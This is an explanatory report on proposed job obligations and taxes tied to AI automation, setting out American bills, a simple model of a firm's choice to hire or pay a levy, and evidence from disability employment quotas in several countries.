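# Would obligations tying automation to job creation work for advanced AI?

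## What does it mean to tie automation to job creation, and who proposes it?

A job obligation is a rule that lets a firm use automation only if it creates jobs, keeps jobs or pays a charge instead. Automation means any machine or software that takes over work people used to do. Governments have long attached employment conditions to things firms want, such as tax relief. Legislatures have returned to the idea because of artificial intelligence (AI), especially models that write text and computer code, answer customers and carry out office tasks. In 2025 and 2026, American legislators wrote bills that would impose such conditions or charges on the use of AI, but no government has yet tried such a law on AI. Supporters hope these laws would reduce unemployment and give the public less reason to resist the technology. Sceptics expect firms to find ways round the rules or adopt useful technology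 more slowly.

### The forms a job obligation can take

Six forms recur in the bills and in older labour law:

- A job-matching rule requires a set number of new jobs for each job or machine automated. The contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in 2025 ties some new port equipment to added posts.
- A headcount floor forbids a firm to fall below a set number or share of human workers. Such a rule might let an insurer with 1,000 claims handlers bring in AI so long as 800 of them stay on the payroll.
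- A quota with a levy requires a firm to employ a set share of a given group or pay a fixed sum for each missing worker. Germany applies one to employers with 20 or more staff, who must give 5% of posts to severely disabled people or pay.
- A charge per job displaced makes the firm pay for each post that automation eliminates. A Mississippi bill set the charge at up to $10,000 a year.
- Tax relief for keeping staff rewards a firm that automates without shrinking. New Jersey legislators have proposed a credit of this kind, worth up to $750,000, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*.
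- A tax on AI that pays for jobs elsewhere takes money from AI companies and spends it on public or charitable employment. Representative Greg Casar's federal bill works this way.

Only the job-matching rule and the headcount floor require a firm to employ people. A quota with a levy lets the firm choose, and it will pay the levy whenever that costs less than employing a worker it does not want. A charge per displaced job also leaves the decision to the employer and only makes dismissal more expensive. Tax relief also encourages employment, but at the treasury's expense.

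A tax on AI that funds jobs elsewhere raises money but doesn't require employers to keep or create jobs, so strictly speaking it is not a job obligation. A bank that buys an AI service bears the same tax, passed on in the price, whether it dismisses half its clerks or hires more. The tax is still relevant here because its sponsors offer it as an answer to the same problem, and because it mostly avoids the need for authorities to find out why a particular job disappeared.

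Two common labels each cover more than one of these forms. A robot tax either taxes automation equipment or its use, or removes an existing tax advantage for such equipment. A token tax applies to tokens, the small units of text or data that an AI model processes or produces.

### The federal bills

Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay a tax based on either the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever tax is higher (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The starting rates would be 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A company that sold tokens with a market value of $10 billion and had $5 billion in AI revenue would pay the $200 million tax on its tokens rather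 than the $150 million tax on its revenue. Calculating the tax both ways presumably makes it harder to avoid by bundling AI with other products at a nominal price.

Those rates apply while unemployment is at 5% or less, and they rise with unemployment above that. According to PRIA's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the trigger is U-4, an official measure that counts both the unemployed and people who have given up looking for work because they believe there is none for them.

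The bill has a separate rule for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can run such a model, so there may be no seller to tax. Instead, the company that deploys the model would pay, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This is the only rule in the bill that makes the tax depend on what a firm does with its staff, and someone would have to establish that the firm's savings on labour came from the model.

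Revenue from the AI tax would fund a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which shares its initials with the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. The agency would make grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions to create jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. PRIA would require these jobs to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, among other conditions. A human would also have to perform each job's main duties, so that recipients couldn't spend the grants on AI.

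According to Congress's record of the bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) was introduced as H.R. 10044 on 6 August 2026 and referred to two House committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, followed on 24 September with the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) presents as a way to make the companies that gain most from AI invest in workers. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three new taxes: one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI usage measured by the data generated, and one on the "excess profits" of AI firms. The taxes would finance an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with a $30 billion appropriation and repay it over time. The fund would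 pay for routes into work that relies on human judgment or physical presence, support small businesses, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. The bill would not require firms to keep or create jobs. It had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it, though his *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers as supporters.

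Later federal bills have moved further from job obligations. On 23 October, Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Under the bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many recent bills in Congress are geared toward training. Outside Congress, Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots and has spoken of reserving some jobs for people.

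### The state bills

State legislators have come closer to charging the individual employer. The Mississippi Legislature's *Mississippi Human Capital Supplemental Tax Act* (2026), or HB 1810, would have applied to employers of 50 or more people whose AI systems displaced workers. It would have charged them $5,000 a year for each of the first ten displaced positions, $7,500 for each of the next forty and the much-quoted top rate of $10,000 for each one beyond fifty. An employer that displaced 60 positions would have owed $450,000 a year, an average of $7,500 per position, after paying half that amount in the first year and three quarters in the second. The charge would have recurred annually because the bill measured cumulative displacement against staffing in the year before the employer introduced the AI.

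The bill would have reduced the tax by $3,000 for each new full-time job in the state that required different skills from the displaced jobs, up to half of the total. If the same employer had created 60 such jobs, one for each it had eliminated, it would have cut its tax by $180,000 and still owed $270,000. The bill also offered a credit for the full cost of retraining displaced workers for other jobs in the firm, up to $7,500 a worker. It therefore rewarded retraining more than hiring, and an employer could not have eliminated the tax through new jobs alone. The bill died on 25 February 2026, less than four weeks after its introduction, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

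The New York State Assembly's *robot tax act* (2025), bill A 3719, is simpler. Despite its title, it would charge corporations for each displaced job and would not tax equipment. When technology replaces an employee, the bill would add a one-time surcharge to the corporation's tax, equal to all the state and local taxes computed on that employee's wage in the final year of employment, whether the worker or the company paid them. That roughly replaces one year of the revenue the state and its localities lose, but it gives an employer who expects to save a salary every year little reason to hold back. The bill's definition of technology includes machinery and computer applications as well as AI, and the bill has no test for deciding whether technology was the reason a worker lost a job. It has sat in committee since January 2026, according to BillTrack50. A separate proposal in the New York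 State Senate would take 2% of a corporation's business income once it had displaced a threshold number of workers.

Minnesota's HF 4369 would delay layoffs caused by automation. Its Senate companion, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4576* (2026), covers employers with the equivalent of 50 or more full-time staff. Before AI or other automation displaced 25 employees or a quarter of the workforce, whichever is fewer, the employer would have to give 90 days' written notice. During those 90 days, it would have to offer each affected worker continued employment or equivalent wages, and pay for an approved retraining course. After that, it could lay them off. An employer that failed to give notice could owe up to 60 days of back pay to each worker, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Any breach of the act would make the employer ineligible for state grants, loans and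 tax incentives for five years.

This is a temporary job obligation, and the employer could satisfy it by paying people to stay at home. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Workers could be shielded from AI-related job loss* reports that a House committee heard the proposal and took no action. On 7 April, the Senate's labor committee recommended an amended version of *SF 4576* and sent it to a second committee. In August, MultiState still listed the proposal as under consideration, and judged that the New York and Mississippi charges had gained no significant traction.

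Legislatures have passed lighter measures. According to the National Law Review, a New York bill on AI and employment began as a direct tax on companies that replaced workers, but the version the legislature passed only required those companies to report.

None of these American bills sets a headcount floor. The best-known prediction that such rules will come is from the research and advisory firm Gartner, which forecast in October 2025 that at least 30% of the world's top economies would introduce "certified human quotas" by 2032. HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas* explains these as legal minimum levels of human involvement in work, which is a looser standard than employment. ASE's *Will Human Quotas be the Next Frontier in Workforce Diversity?* mentions new posts such as AI reviewers and auditors, and one reviewer who approves the output of a system that replaced fifty people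 might count as human involvement. Gartner (2025) also predicted that AI would create more jobs than it eliminates, so its quota forecast does not rest on an expectation of mass unemployment. The forecast is a guess about politics, and the bills so far give it little support.

### How many jobs AI has cost so far

The most-cited American figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts the job cuts employers announce. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 total is 21% of all announced cuts, but less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls.

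The figure could be too high or too low. It relies on the reasons employers give, and a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales. It also leaves out jobs that firms quietly never fill. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to state whether a mass layoff is due to AI, and Giella found that no notice cited AI in the first year. Blake wrote in October that AI had not yet caused widespread unemployment.

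The bills respond more to job losses their sponsors expect than to losses that have already happened. Representative Casar cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of unemployment on a scale not seen since the Great Depression. Revenue would also depend on how many jobs are lost. Mississippi's top rate, applied to all 142,393 job cuts, would raise about $1.4 billion a year, less than a twentieth of what Kelly's fund would start with.

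### How to tell whether a rule creates jobs

No job obligation on AI exists, so the evidence has to come from hiring quotas, training levies, conditional tax relief, port contracts and taxes on robots. Interpreting this evidence requires four ideas from the evaluation of such policies.

An additional job is one that would not have existed without the rule. If a firm planned to hire eight people and hires ten to qualify for a tax credit, it has created two additional jobs, even if it claims the credit for all ten.

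The counterfactual is what would have happened without the rule, or without the machine. Suppose a Mississippi employer had 100 clerks in the year before it installed AI and has 80 now. That is a loss of 20 jobs, but if falling orders would have eliminated 15 of them anyway, AI accounts for five. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers look for a group that can stand in for it.

Regression discontinuity compares firms just below and just above the threshold where a rule begins to apply. If a quota starts at 50 employees, firms with 49 and firms with 50 should be much alike, so the quota probably caused any sudden jump at 50 in hiring from the protected group. The comparison is misleading if firms stay at 49 to avoid the rule, which shows up as bunching, an unusual cluster of firms just below the threshold. The method also provides little evidence about firms with 5,000 employees.

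Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in two groups, only one of which is subject to the rule. If employment grows by 4% in a state that adopts a charge on automation and by 6% in a similar state that does not, the estimated effect of the charge is a reduction in employment growth of two percentage points. This estimate depends on the assumption that employment would have grown at the same rate in both states without the charge.

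## What would a firm do when told to hire or pay?

Suppose a job-matching rule required a firm to create one new job for every job it automated, or pay a fixed yearly levy. The firm could keep its current worker, automate the job and hire somebody for different work, or automate and pay. A small model of a single job shows which it would choose, assuming it wants the largest profit, knows its costs and obeys the rule.

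### The two conditions

The choice depends on six yearly amounts:

- w is what a worker costs, including taxes and benefits. For simplicity, the present worker and the new one cost the same.
- c is the cost of AI that does the present worker's job.
- g is any further gain from using AI, such as faster service.
- v is the value of what the new worker would produce.
- F is the cost of finding the new worker and fitting them in, spread over the years they are likely to stay.
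- L is the levy.

c has to cover much more than a software subscription. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) includes a share of the cost of developing the system, the cost of running it, and allowances for unreliable output, breaches of regulation and damage to the firm's reputation.

Hiring the new worker costs the firm w + F and brings in v, so the net cost is w − v + F. The firm hires rather than pays if that is less than the levy:

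w − v + F < L

If v is greater than w + F, the net cost is negative and the firm would have hired without any rule. The new job would satisfy the authorities, but the rule would not have created it.

Automating the old job saves w − c and brings in g. Against that, the firm must set the cost of meeting the obligation in the cheaper of the two ways. It automates if

g + w − c > the smaller of L and w − v + F

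When g is zero, a firm will both automate and hire only if w − c is greater than w − v + F, which simplifies to v > c + F. The wage cancels out because the firm employs one person before the change and one after it, so its wage bill stays the same. The new worker's output therefore has to cover the added costs of the AI and recruitment.

### A worked example

Suppose a clerk costs a firm $60,000 a year and AI could do the same work for $15,000, with no other gain. Finding a new worker and fitting them in would cost $5,000 a year. Without the rule, automation would save the firm $45,000 a year.

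| Value of new worker's output (v) | Levy (L) | Net cost of hiring | What the firm does | Yearly gain from automating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | Automates and pays | $25,000 |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 | Automates and hires | $20,000 |
| $10,000 | $30,000 | $55,000 | Automates and pays | $15,000 |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | Keeps the clerk | None (it would lose $5,000) |

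A levy of $30,000 creates a job in one of these firms and raises revenue from another, where a levy of $50,000 would delay the automation. A high enough levy will lead a firm to hire if a new worker would produce more than c + F, which is $20,000 here, but no levy will create a job if the worker would produce less. When v is $40,000, any levy above $25,000 leads to a hire, and raising it further changes nothing because the firm never pays it. When v is $10,000, the firm pays any levy up to $45,000 and keeps its clerk if the levy is higher. Even a levy of $100,000 would not make it automate and hire, because hiring would cost $55,000 and automation saves only $45,000.

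A high levy can therefore create new jobs only if there is other work in which people are worth more to the firm than the AI and the recruitment cost. Training might raise v, and a good placement service might lower F.

The clerk in the last row keeps the job only while AI costs at least $10,000. Below that price, automation saves more than the $50,000 levy, so the firm automates and pays the levy. A levy fixed in dollars delays automation only until the savings exceed it.

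The American bills set their charges far below the levels in this example. Under the Mississippi bill's top rate of $10,000 a year, the firm would still have been $35,000 better off automating. The bill's $3,000 credit for a new job was an even weaker incentive, since it would have added only workers who cost up to $3,000 more to employ than their work was worth.

Maryland's *Automation Technology Deployment Assessment and Displaced Employee Retraining Fund* bill (2026) would have imposed a one-time charge of $900 for each displaced employee, roughly what the firm in the example would save in a week. An employer could have halved the charge by giving 12 weeks of severance pay or offering certified retraining. The sponsor withdrew the bill, according to the Maryland General Assembly.

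### How published models compare

*The Effects of a Disability Employment Quota* (Krekó and Telegdy, 2022) uses the same hiring condition in a model of Hungary's quota, which, like Germany's, is backed by a charge. A firm in the model hires if the worker's wage plus the fixed cost of hiring is no more than the worker's output plus the tax the firm avoids. In the symbols used here, this is the same inequality rearranged as w + F ≤ v + L.

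Their version adds two complications. Firms act on what they expect a worker to produce and cost, so an employer who overestimates the cost of adapting a workplace may pay the tax when hiring would have been cheaper. The tax can also raise wages and search costs, because many firms end up looking for the same small group of people. Wages and search costs would probably rise less under a job-matching rule that let firms hire anyone, especially if automation were putting people out of work.

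The Hungarian case also shows how much depends on what counts as a job. A half-time post at the minimum wage filled one place in the quota, and from 2010 the tax was 1.7 times the wage cost of such a post. Krekó and Telegdy point out that a firm could have saved money by hiring someone to do nothing, yet most firms paid the tax. Search costs may explain part of this. The economists also suggest that employers feared demotivating other staff, who would see a colleague being paid to do nothing.

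The same temptation would arise in the worked example if the rule accepted a half-time post costing $20,000. With F at $5,000, a sham job, which exists on paper but involves no real work, would cost $25,000 a year. A firm facing a $30,000 levy would save $5,000 by creating one.

The quota applies whether or not a firm automates, so the Hungarian model doesn't cover the decision to automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models that decision. Its firm has many tasks and saves w − c on each one it automates, less any tax per automated task. Each further task is harder to automate than the one before, so the firm stops when the next would cost more to integrate than it saves.

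This makes the effect of a levy more gradual than in the single-job model. For example, a firm with 100 clerks might save $45,000 a year on each job it automates, before integration costs that rise steadily from almost nothing for the first job to $90,000 a year for the hundredth. Leaving aside any effect on customers' spending, the firm would automate 50 jobs without a levy. If it had to pay $18,000 a year for each automated job, and hiring cost more than that, it would automate 30. The levy would keep 20 people in their jobs and raise $540,000 a year.

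In the model by Banerjee and colleagues, a firm assigns a whole task to either a person or an AI, whichever is cheaper after accounting for risk. Requiring a human share can keep both in use, so where AI is cheaper, the firm employs only the required minimum of people. Likewise, a firm under a job-matching rule would create only the required number of jobs when new workers cost more than they produce.

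### Why a flat levy weighs more on low-wage firms

A levy that is the same for every job is a larger share of a small salary. Suppose a second firm pays its workers half as much as the firm in the first row of the table, or $30,000. Its AI cost and the new worker's output are also half as large, at $7,500 and $20,000. If F stays at $5,000, the net cost of hiring is $15,000, so the second firm would hire rather than pay a levy of $20,000, while the first firm would pay the levy.

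The levy also discourages automation more at the lower wage. Automating a $30,000 job saves $22,500, so a $25,000 levy stops it if the firm has no useful work for a new employee. The firm with $60,000 clerks would pay the same levy and keep $20,000 of its saving.

Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2009), in *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?*, expected this pattern in Austria, where the charge for each missing disabled worker does not depend on the firm's wages. Krekó and Telegdy add a second reason. Firms that pay most of their staff well tend to pay newcomers well too, regardless of how productive they are, which makes an unproductive hire more expensive. Low-wage firms did respond more strongly in both countries.

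A flat levy on AI would therefore protect poorly paid jobs most and do very little for programmers or financial analysts, unless AI that could do their work were expensive. A levy set as a percentage of the lost salary would spread the protection more evenly. New York's proposed one-time surcharge comes close to this because it rises with the lost wage.

### Responses the model leaves out

The model has no size threshold, so it leaves out bunching, where firms stay just below a threshold to avoid the obligation. Krekó and Telegdy include this option. In their model, a firm near the threshold employs one fewer worker if the profit it loses is smaller than both the tax and the net cost of the required hire. Hungarian firms did bunch below the threshold after the tax rose.

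Mississippi's threshold of 50 employees could also have given some employers a reason to replace more workers. If the state had counted staff after the cuts, an employer with 59 people that replaced nine of them would have had 50 left and owed $45,000 a year once the tax was fully phased in. If it had replaced one more, it would have had 49 employees and owed no tax.

Other firms may close a site or move its work. The model can include this as another cost for the firm to compare. If moving the clerk's work to a state without the rule cost the equivalent of $12,000 a year, the firm would move it in all four rows of the table, and the rule would produce neither a job nor revenue. The cost of the cheapest way to avoid a levy therefore limits what the levy can achieve. The Maryland General Assembly's bill would have exempted the closure or relocation of an entire facility. A call centre that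 replaced 100 of its 200 staff with AI would have owed $90,000 at the full rate. If the firm had instead closed the centre and served the same customers with AI from another state, it would have owed nothing.

Keeping the clerk may not work for long either. If competitors that the rule doesn't cover automate and cut their prices, a firm that doesn't automate could lose customers, and the clerk could then lose the job.

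Firms can also shrink their workforce without dismissing anyone, by giving new openings to AI. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems compete for vacancies. When AI cost 70% as much as a person, introducing it left about 12 fewer people in work. When the simulation made dismissal too expensive to be worthwhile, five people still missed out on jobs because AI filled openings they would have taken. A rule that counts only dismissals would miss these losses. The Maryland bill left out voluntary departures and retirements, while the Mississippi Legislature's bill covered positions "left unfilled due to AI implementation" as well as those eliminated.

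Levies face a harder problem in the same simulation because firms change size. Cheap AI lowers costs, so firms expand and some of the new jobs go to people. When Fofanah raised the cost of AI to equal the human wage, firms dismissed nobody, yet the number of people out of work because of AI rose from about 12 to 28. Firms had 277 positions, compared with 312 when AI was cheap, and AI still filled many of the vacancies. The simulation holds wages fixed, uses invented parameters, and lets AI apply for jobs without the delays that people face, so its numbers can't be applied to a real economy. But it shows how a charge that makes AI more expensive to use could reduce employment by keeping firms small, an effect that a model of one job in one firm cannot capture.

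## Do quotas backed by a levy raise employment?

Disability employment quotas are the longest-running rules requiring firms to hire or pay. Governments created the first ones after the First World War to find work for injured veterans. More than 100 countries now have some version, according to *The Effects of Disability Hiring Quotas*, an interview about Christiane Szerman's research on Brazil (Szerman and Phillips 2024). Quotas backed by a levy usually lead firms to employ more disabled people, although many firms pay the levy instead. Economists disagree about whether other workers lose jobs as a result. This matters for AI because job obligations are meant to raise total employment or stop it from falling.

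### How a quota works

The law sets the share of places that must go to disabled people, the levy, and the firm size at which the quota begins. A public body decides who counts as disabled.

Austria requires firms to employ one disabled worker for every 25 non-disabled workers. A firm with 75 non-disabled workers and one disabled worker is two short, and in 2006 it would have paid a levy of €206 a month for each missing worker, or €4,944 a year in total. According to a 2009 working paper by Lalive and colleagues, a worker counts as disabled if a medical expert finds that a disorder reduces their capacity to work by at least half, and a federal office checks every firm's numbers on the first day of each month. The levy pays for subsidies to firms that employ disabled people.

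Hungary, like Germany, requires disabled workers to make up 5% of a firm's staff, and firms settle the levy with the tax authority every quarter. Germany has a simpler rule for small firms, which must employ one disabled worker if they have 20 to 39 staff and two if they have 40 to 59. German firms that pay the levy still have a legal duty to hire and can face a further fine of up to €10,000. In practice, they can choose to pay the levy instead of hiring, because the authorities imposed only two such fines in 2010, according to *To Include or Not to Include?* (Hiesinger, 2022).

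Brazil relies on inspectors to enforce its quota. When they find a firm short, it has a grace period in which to hire. After that, it faces a fine of between 2.35 and 235 times the monthly minimum wage for each worker it still lacks.

### How many more disabled people firms employ

Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013), in *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand For Disabled Workers?*, compared Austrian firms on either side of the size at which the levy begins. Firms with 25 non-disabled workers employed about 0.04 more disabled workers than they would have without the levy, an increase of 12%. Larger firms employed 0.08 more for each additional disabled worker the quota required. Low-wage firms responded most. Raising the levy increased the effect, while a bonus for firms that exceeded their quota slightly weakened it.

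Austrian firms were also slow to respond. The 2009 paper followed growing firms as they passed the threshold and found that the quota had led only about 0.6% of them to comply in the first month and about 3% after two years.

The Austrian levy was small, at about 8% of the median wage in firms near the threshold. Hungary tried a much larger one in 2010, when it raised its levy from 174,000 forints a year for each missing worker to 964,000 (about $4,600). The new levy equaled 31% of the cost of an average full-time worker and was 1.7 times the cost of the cheapest way to comply.

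Krekó and Telegdy found that in 2008, firms just above the threshold of 20 staff employed no more disabled workers than firms just below it. A gap of 0.11 workers per firm appeared in 2009, after the government announced the levy increase. In 2010 and 2011, the quota led firms just above the threshold to employ 0.24 to 0.29 more disabled workers each. Firms with 15 to 19 staff had only 0.08 disabled workers on average, so the proportional increase was very large, even though it amounted to roughly one person for every four firms.

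These figures are probably too high. Some firms stayed below 20 staff to avoid the levy, and they were mostly firms that would not have hired a disabled worker anyway. Their absence made the firms above the threshold look more willing to hire than firms in general. To correct for this, Krekó and Telegdy estimated how many firms had held down their size. In simulated data, they moved that many firms, chosen at random, back above the threshold without changing how many disabled people each employed. The estimated effect fell to about 0.16, which they treat as a lower bound.

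Hiesinger studied German firms around the second threshold, where the requirement rises from one disabled worker to two. Firms with 40 staff employed 0.39 more disabled workers because of the rule, 47% more than firms just below the threshold. Correcting for firms that held down their size reduced the effect to 0.20 workers.

| Threshold | Levy for a missing worker | Extra disabled workers per firm | Lower bound | Source |
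|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 25 non-disabled staff | About 8% of the median wage | 0.04 | Above zero | Lalive and colleagues |
| Hungary, 20 staff | 31% of an average worker's labour cost | 0.24–0.29 | 0.16 | Krekó and Telegdy |
| Germany, 40 staff | 4–8% of gross pay | 0.39 | 0.20 | Hiesinger |

The requirement rises by one place at each of these thresholds, so the third column shows roughly what share of the newly required places employers filled because of the rule. Even the highest estimate is about four in ten.

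The size of the levy doesn't explain the differences, since German firms responded at least as strongly as Hungarian firms to a levy that was much smaller relative to pay. The supply of suitable workers seems to matter. In Hungary, the levy added 0.57 workers per firm among low-wage firms in regions with many disabled people, compared with 0.13 among high-wage firms in regions with few. In Austria, registered disabled people made up about 2% of total employment in 1999, when the quota required twice that share, so firms could not all have complied, however high the levy.

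Evidence from other countries is thinner. Krekó and Telegdy cite Mori and Sakamoto's finding that Japanese firms at a threshold of 300 staff employed 1.42 more disabled workers than firms just below it. The 1.8% quota required about five at that size. Firms just below the threshold already employed 87% of the number the quota would have required, compared with 11% in Hungary.

Krekó (2019), in *Effect of employment tax incentives*, reports that Malo and Pagán found a small and only marginally significant effect in Spain, where the quota has no levy behind it. Nazarov and colleagues found that more disabled people entered the labour market after South Korea extended its quota to smaller firms and raised the fine, but that these changes did little for their chances of having a job.

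Chile introduced a 1% quota for disabled workers in larger firms in 2018. *Disability Employment Quotas* (Duryea, Martínez and Smith, 2024) compared changes over time in firms covered by the law and firms that were not. The number of disabled people working in the covered firms rose by 15–20%.

### Firms that pay and firms that stay small

Most of the jobs that Hungary's quota required for disabled workers stayed unfilled even after the government raised the levy. Firms would have needed about 74,000 disabled workers to avoid paying, but they had fewer than 19,500, or 26% of that number. Revenue from the levy rose from 0.06% of GDP in 2009 to 0.24% in 2011, when it was about an eighth of corporate tax revenue. If firms had changed nothing, revenue should have risen about five and a half times, as the levy did. It rose only about fourfold, presumably because some firms hired, some shrank and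 the recession had reduced the number of staff used to calculate the quota.

High revenue from a hiring levy is therefore a sign that firms have left many required places unfilled. Germany collected almost €696 million from its levy in 2019. In 2011, 60% of German employers with 20 or more staff missed their quota, and 26% employed no severely disabled people. Hiesinger reports that those shares have hardly changed since.

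High revenue also shows that the authorities are collecting the levy. Hungarian tax receipts for 2013 imply that firms paid for 47,900 missing workers, close to the 49,100 that Krekó and Telegdy calculated from firms' own staff figures. Low revenue is harder to interpret, because it could mean that firms are complying or that nobody is making them pay.

Without an automatic levy, compliance depends on inspection. In Brazil, inspections and fines increased the hiring of disabled people by about 7%, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Enforcement Spillovers Boost the Effectiveness of Disability Employment Quotas?* (2024). Word of the enforcement also spread between connected firms, and this could have up to twice as much effect on disabled employment as the fines themselves.

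Some firms avoided both hiring disabled workers and paying the levy by staying small. Krekó and Telegdy estimate that 1,152 Hungarian firms, 12% of those with 15 to 25 staff, kept their staff below 20 in 2010 because of the levy. If each gave up one post, the levy prevented 1,152 jobs, although some firms may have contracted work out or lengthened hours instead. Firms that had no disabled employee before the levy rose were the most likely to end up below the threshold.

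Bunching was less common elsewhere. About 2% of German firms near the 40-staff threshold appear to have adjusted their size. Hiesinger points out that German firms can do this without losing labour, by asking existing staff to work longer or by using apprentices and people on very short hours, who do not count towards a firm's size. Lalive and colleagues found some manipulation in Austria in 2013, after finding no convincing sign of it in 2009. Krekó and Telegdy cite studies of Spain and Japan that found none.

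In 2012 Hungary raised the threshold from 20 to 25 staff. Within a year, firms no longer bunched below 20, and the extra employment of disabled workers just above 20 had disappeared. A new jump of 0.29 disabled workers per firm appeared at 25. This is strong evidence that the levy had caused both the bunching and the extra employment. It also suggests that the extra jobs in firms with 20 to 24 staff did not last once the levy stopped applying to those firms.

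The effect at the new threshold fell to between 0.12 and 0.15 in 2013 and 2014. By then, the government had raised the minimum wage by 19% while leaving the levy unchanged, so hiring cost more relative to paying the levy. It had also tightened the medical test, which reduced the number of people who could fill the quota.

### Where the extra workers came from

A firm can move closer to its quota without hiring anyone if an existing employee gains official disability status. Lalive and colleagues (2009) examined where the extra disabled workers in Austrian firms were employed when they received that status. About 50% already worked for the firm, 42% worked for another firm and 8% had no job. The published estimate implies 40 extra disabled workers per 1,000 firms at the threshold. If the same shares apply, only about three of them had no job when they received the status.

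Those shares probably understate the benefit. A worker who becomes disabled may lose the job without a quota, so keeping that person employed is a gain. Someone who had a job when registered may also have lost it before the new firm hired them. But the shares show how far the number of disabled workers in a firm can rise without anyone moving from unemployment into work.

In Chile, about a third of the increase in disabled employment came from firms relabelling existing staff as disabled. IDB's *How Do Laws and Nudges Affect Compliance with Disability Employment Quotas?* (2024) reports an experiment in which Duryea and colleagues sent official reminder letters to firms covered by the quota. This raised disabled employment by 0.13 workers per firm, but most of that increase was relabelling too. The letters seem to have prompted firms to check their existing staff before looking for new people.

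Szerman's results for Brazil are more encouraging. Most of the disabled people firms hired had been out of work, although firms tended to put them in low-paid jobs and preferred people with milder disabilities.

### Whether other workers lose jobs

The threshold studies count disabled workers, so they can't show whether total employment rose. Studies of that question in Brazil have reached opposite conclusions.

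Brazil's quota for disabled workers begins at 100 staff and rises in steps to 5% for firms with more than 1,000. *Employment and Welfare Effects of the Quota for Disabled Workers in Brazil* (De Souza, 2023) compared firms that inspectors had visited with firms they would visit later. Over two years, the inspected firms hired 20% more disabled workers, but their total staff fell by 3% and their non-disabled staff by 4%. Agricultural firms cut employment by 18%, while manufacturing and education firms made no cuts. The losses were larger in firms close to one of the steps, which suggests they shrank to reduce the number of disabled people they had to employ.

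De Souza found the same pattern across regions. Where large firms provided more of the jobs, and the quota therefore had more force, more disabled people joined the labour force but fewer non-disabled people had work.

Szerman also compared regions, taking into account how close each was to an inspection office. Disabled people gained jobs in the regions where the quota had more force, and other workers did not lose jobs or wages. Firms' profits did not fall, which fits Szerman's estimate that the new workers produced about as much as they cost.

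Part of the disagreement may come from which firms are compared. Szerman compared inspected firms just above 100 staff with firms just below. De Souza rejects such comparisons because inspectors rarely visit firms with fewer than 100 staff, and most of those they do visit used to be larger. If the smaller firms were already shrinking, they would make job losses in the larger ones harder to detect. That would not explain why the two economists also disagree about whole regions.

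The March 2025 revision of de Souza's *Employment and Welfare Effects of the Quota for Disabled Workers in Brazil* lowers the estimated loss of welfare, a measure of how well off people are overall, from 0.33% in the 2023 version to 0.026%. It still finds smaller firms and fewer jobs for non-disabled workers.

Duryea and colleagues found no harm to firms or to other workers in Chile. But a 1% quota requires little of a firm, so any harm would be hard to detect. *Diversity and/or Inclusion?*, an *Organization Science* study of Brazil's quota, finds that firms' responses can help disabled people who are looking for work but unintentionally disadvantage those who already have jobs.

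The evidence is compatible with either a small rise or a small fall in total employment. Szerman's results imply a rise, because people left unemployment and nobody else lost a job, while de Souza's imply a fall.

### How far this carries over to AI

Disability quotas are meant to change who has a job, while a job obligation on AI must increase total employment. A German firm with 40 staff that loses two clerks and fills both vacancies with disabled applicants has met its quota and still has 40 staff. Under a job-matching rule, the same hires would add no jobs, because the firm would have filled those vacancies anyway. The number of extra disabled workers in Austria, Hungary and Germany therefore does not measure additional jobs.

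This difference also affects how large a levy needs to be. Suppose a firm has a vacancy and two applicants who would each cost $60,000 a year, and the disabled applicant would produce $2,000 less. A levy of $3,000 would change the firm's choice, because it needs to fill the post either way. A job-matching rule requires the firm to create a post it doesn't need. In the earlier example of a $60,000 worker who would produce $40,000, the levy had to exceed $25,000. The Austrian and German levies, at less than a tenth of pay, could influence the choice between two applicants but would rarely be enough to make a firm create a post.

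The Hungarian levy is a closer match, because it was large enough to cover the cost of employing a worker who produced nothing. Even so, firms left most of the required places empty. Part of the reason was a shortage of eligible workers, which would matter less under a job-matching rule. The levy's effect was more than twice as large in regions with more disabled people, but even the firms that responded most, low-wage firms in those regions, added only 0.57 workers for each required place.

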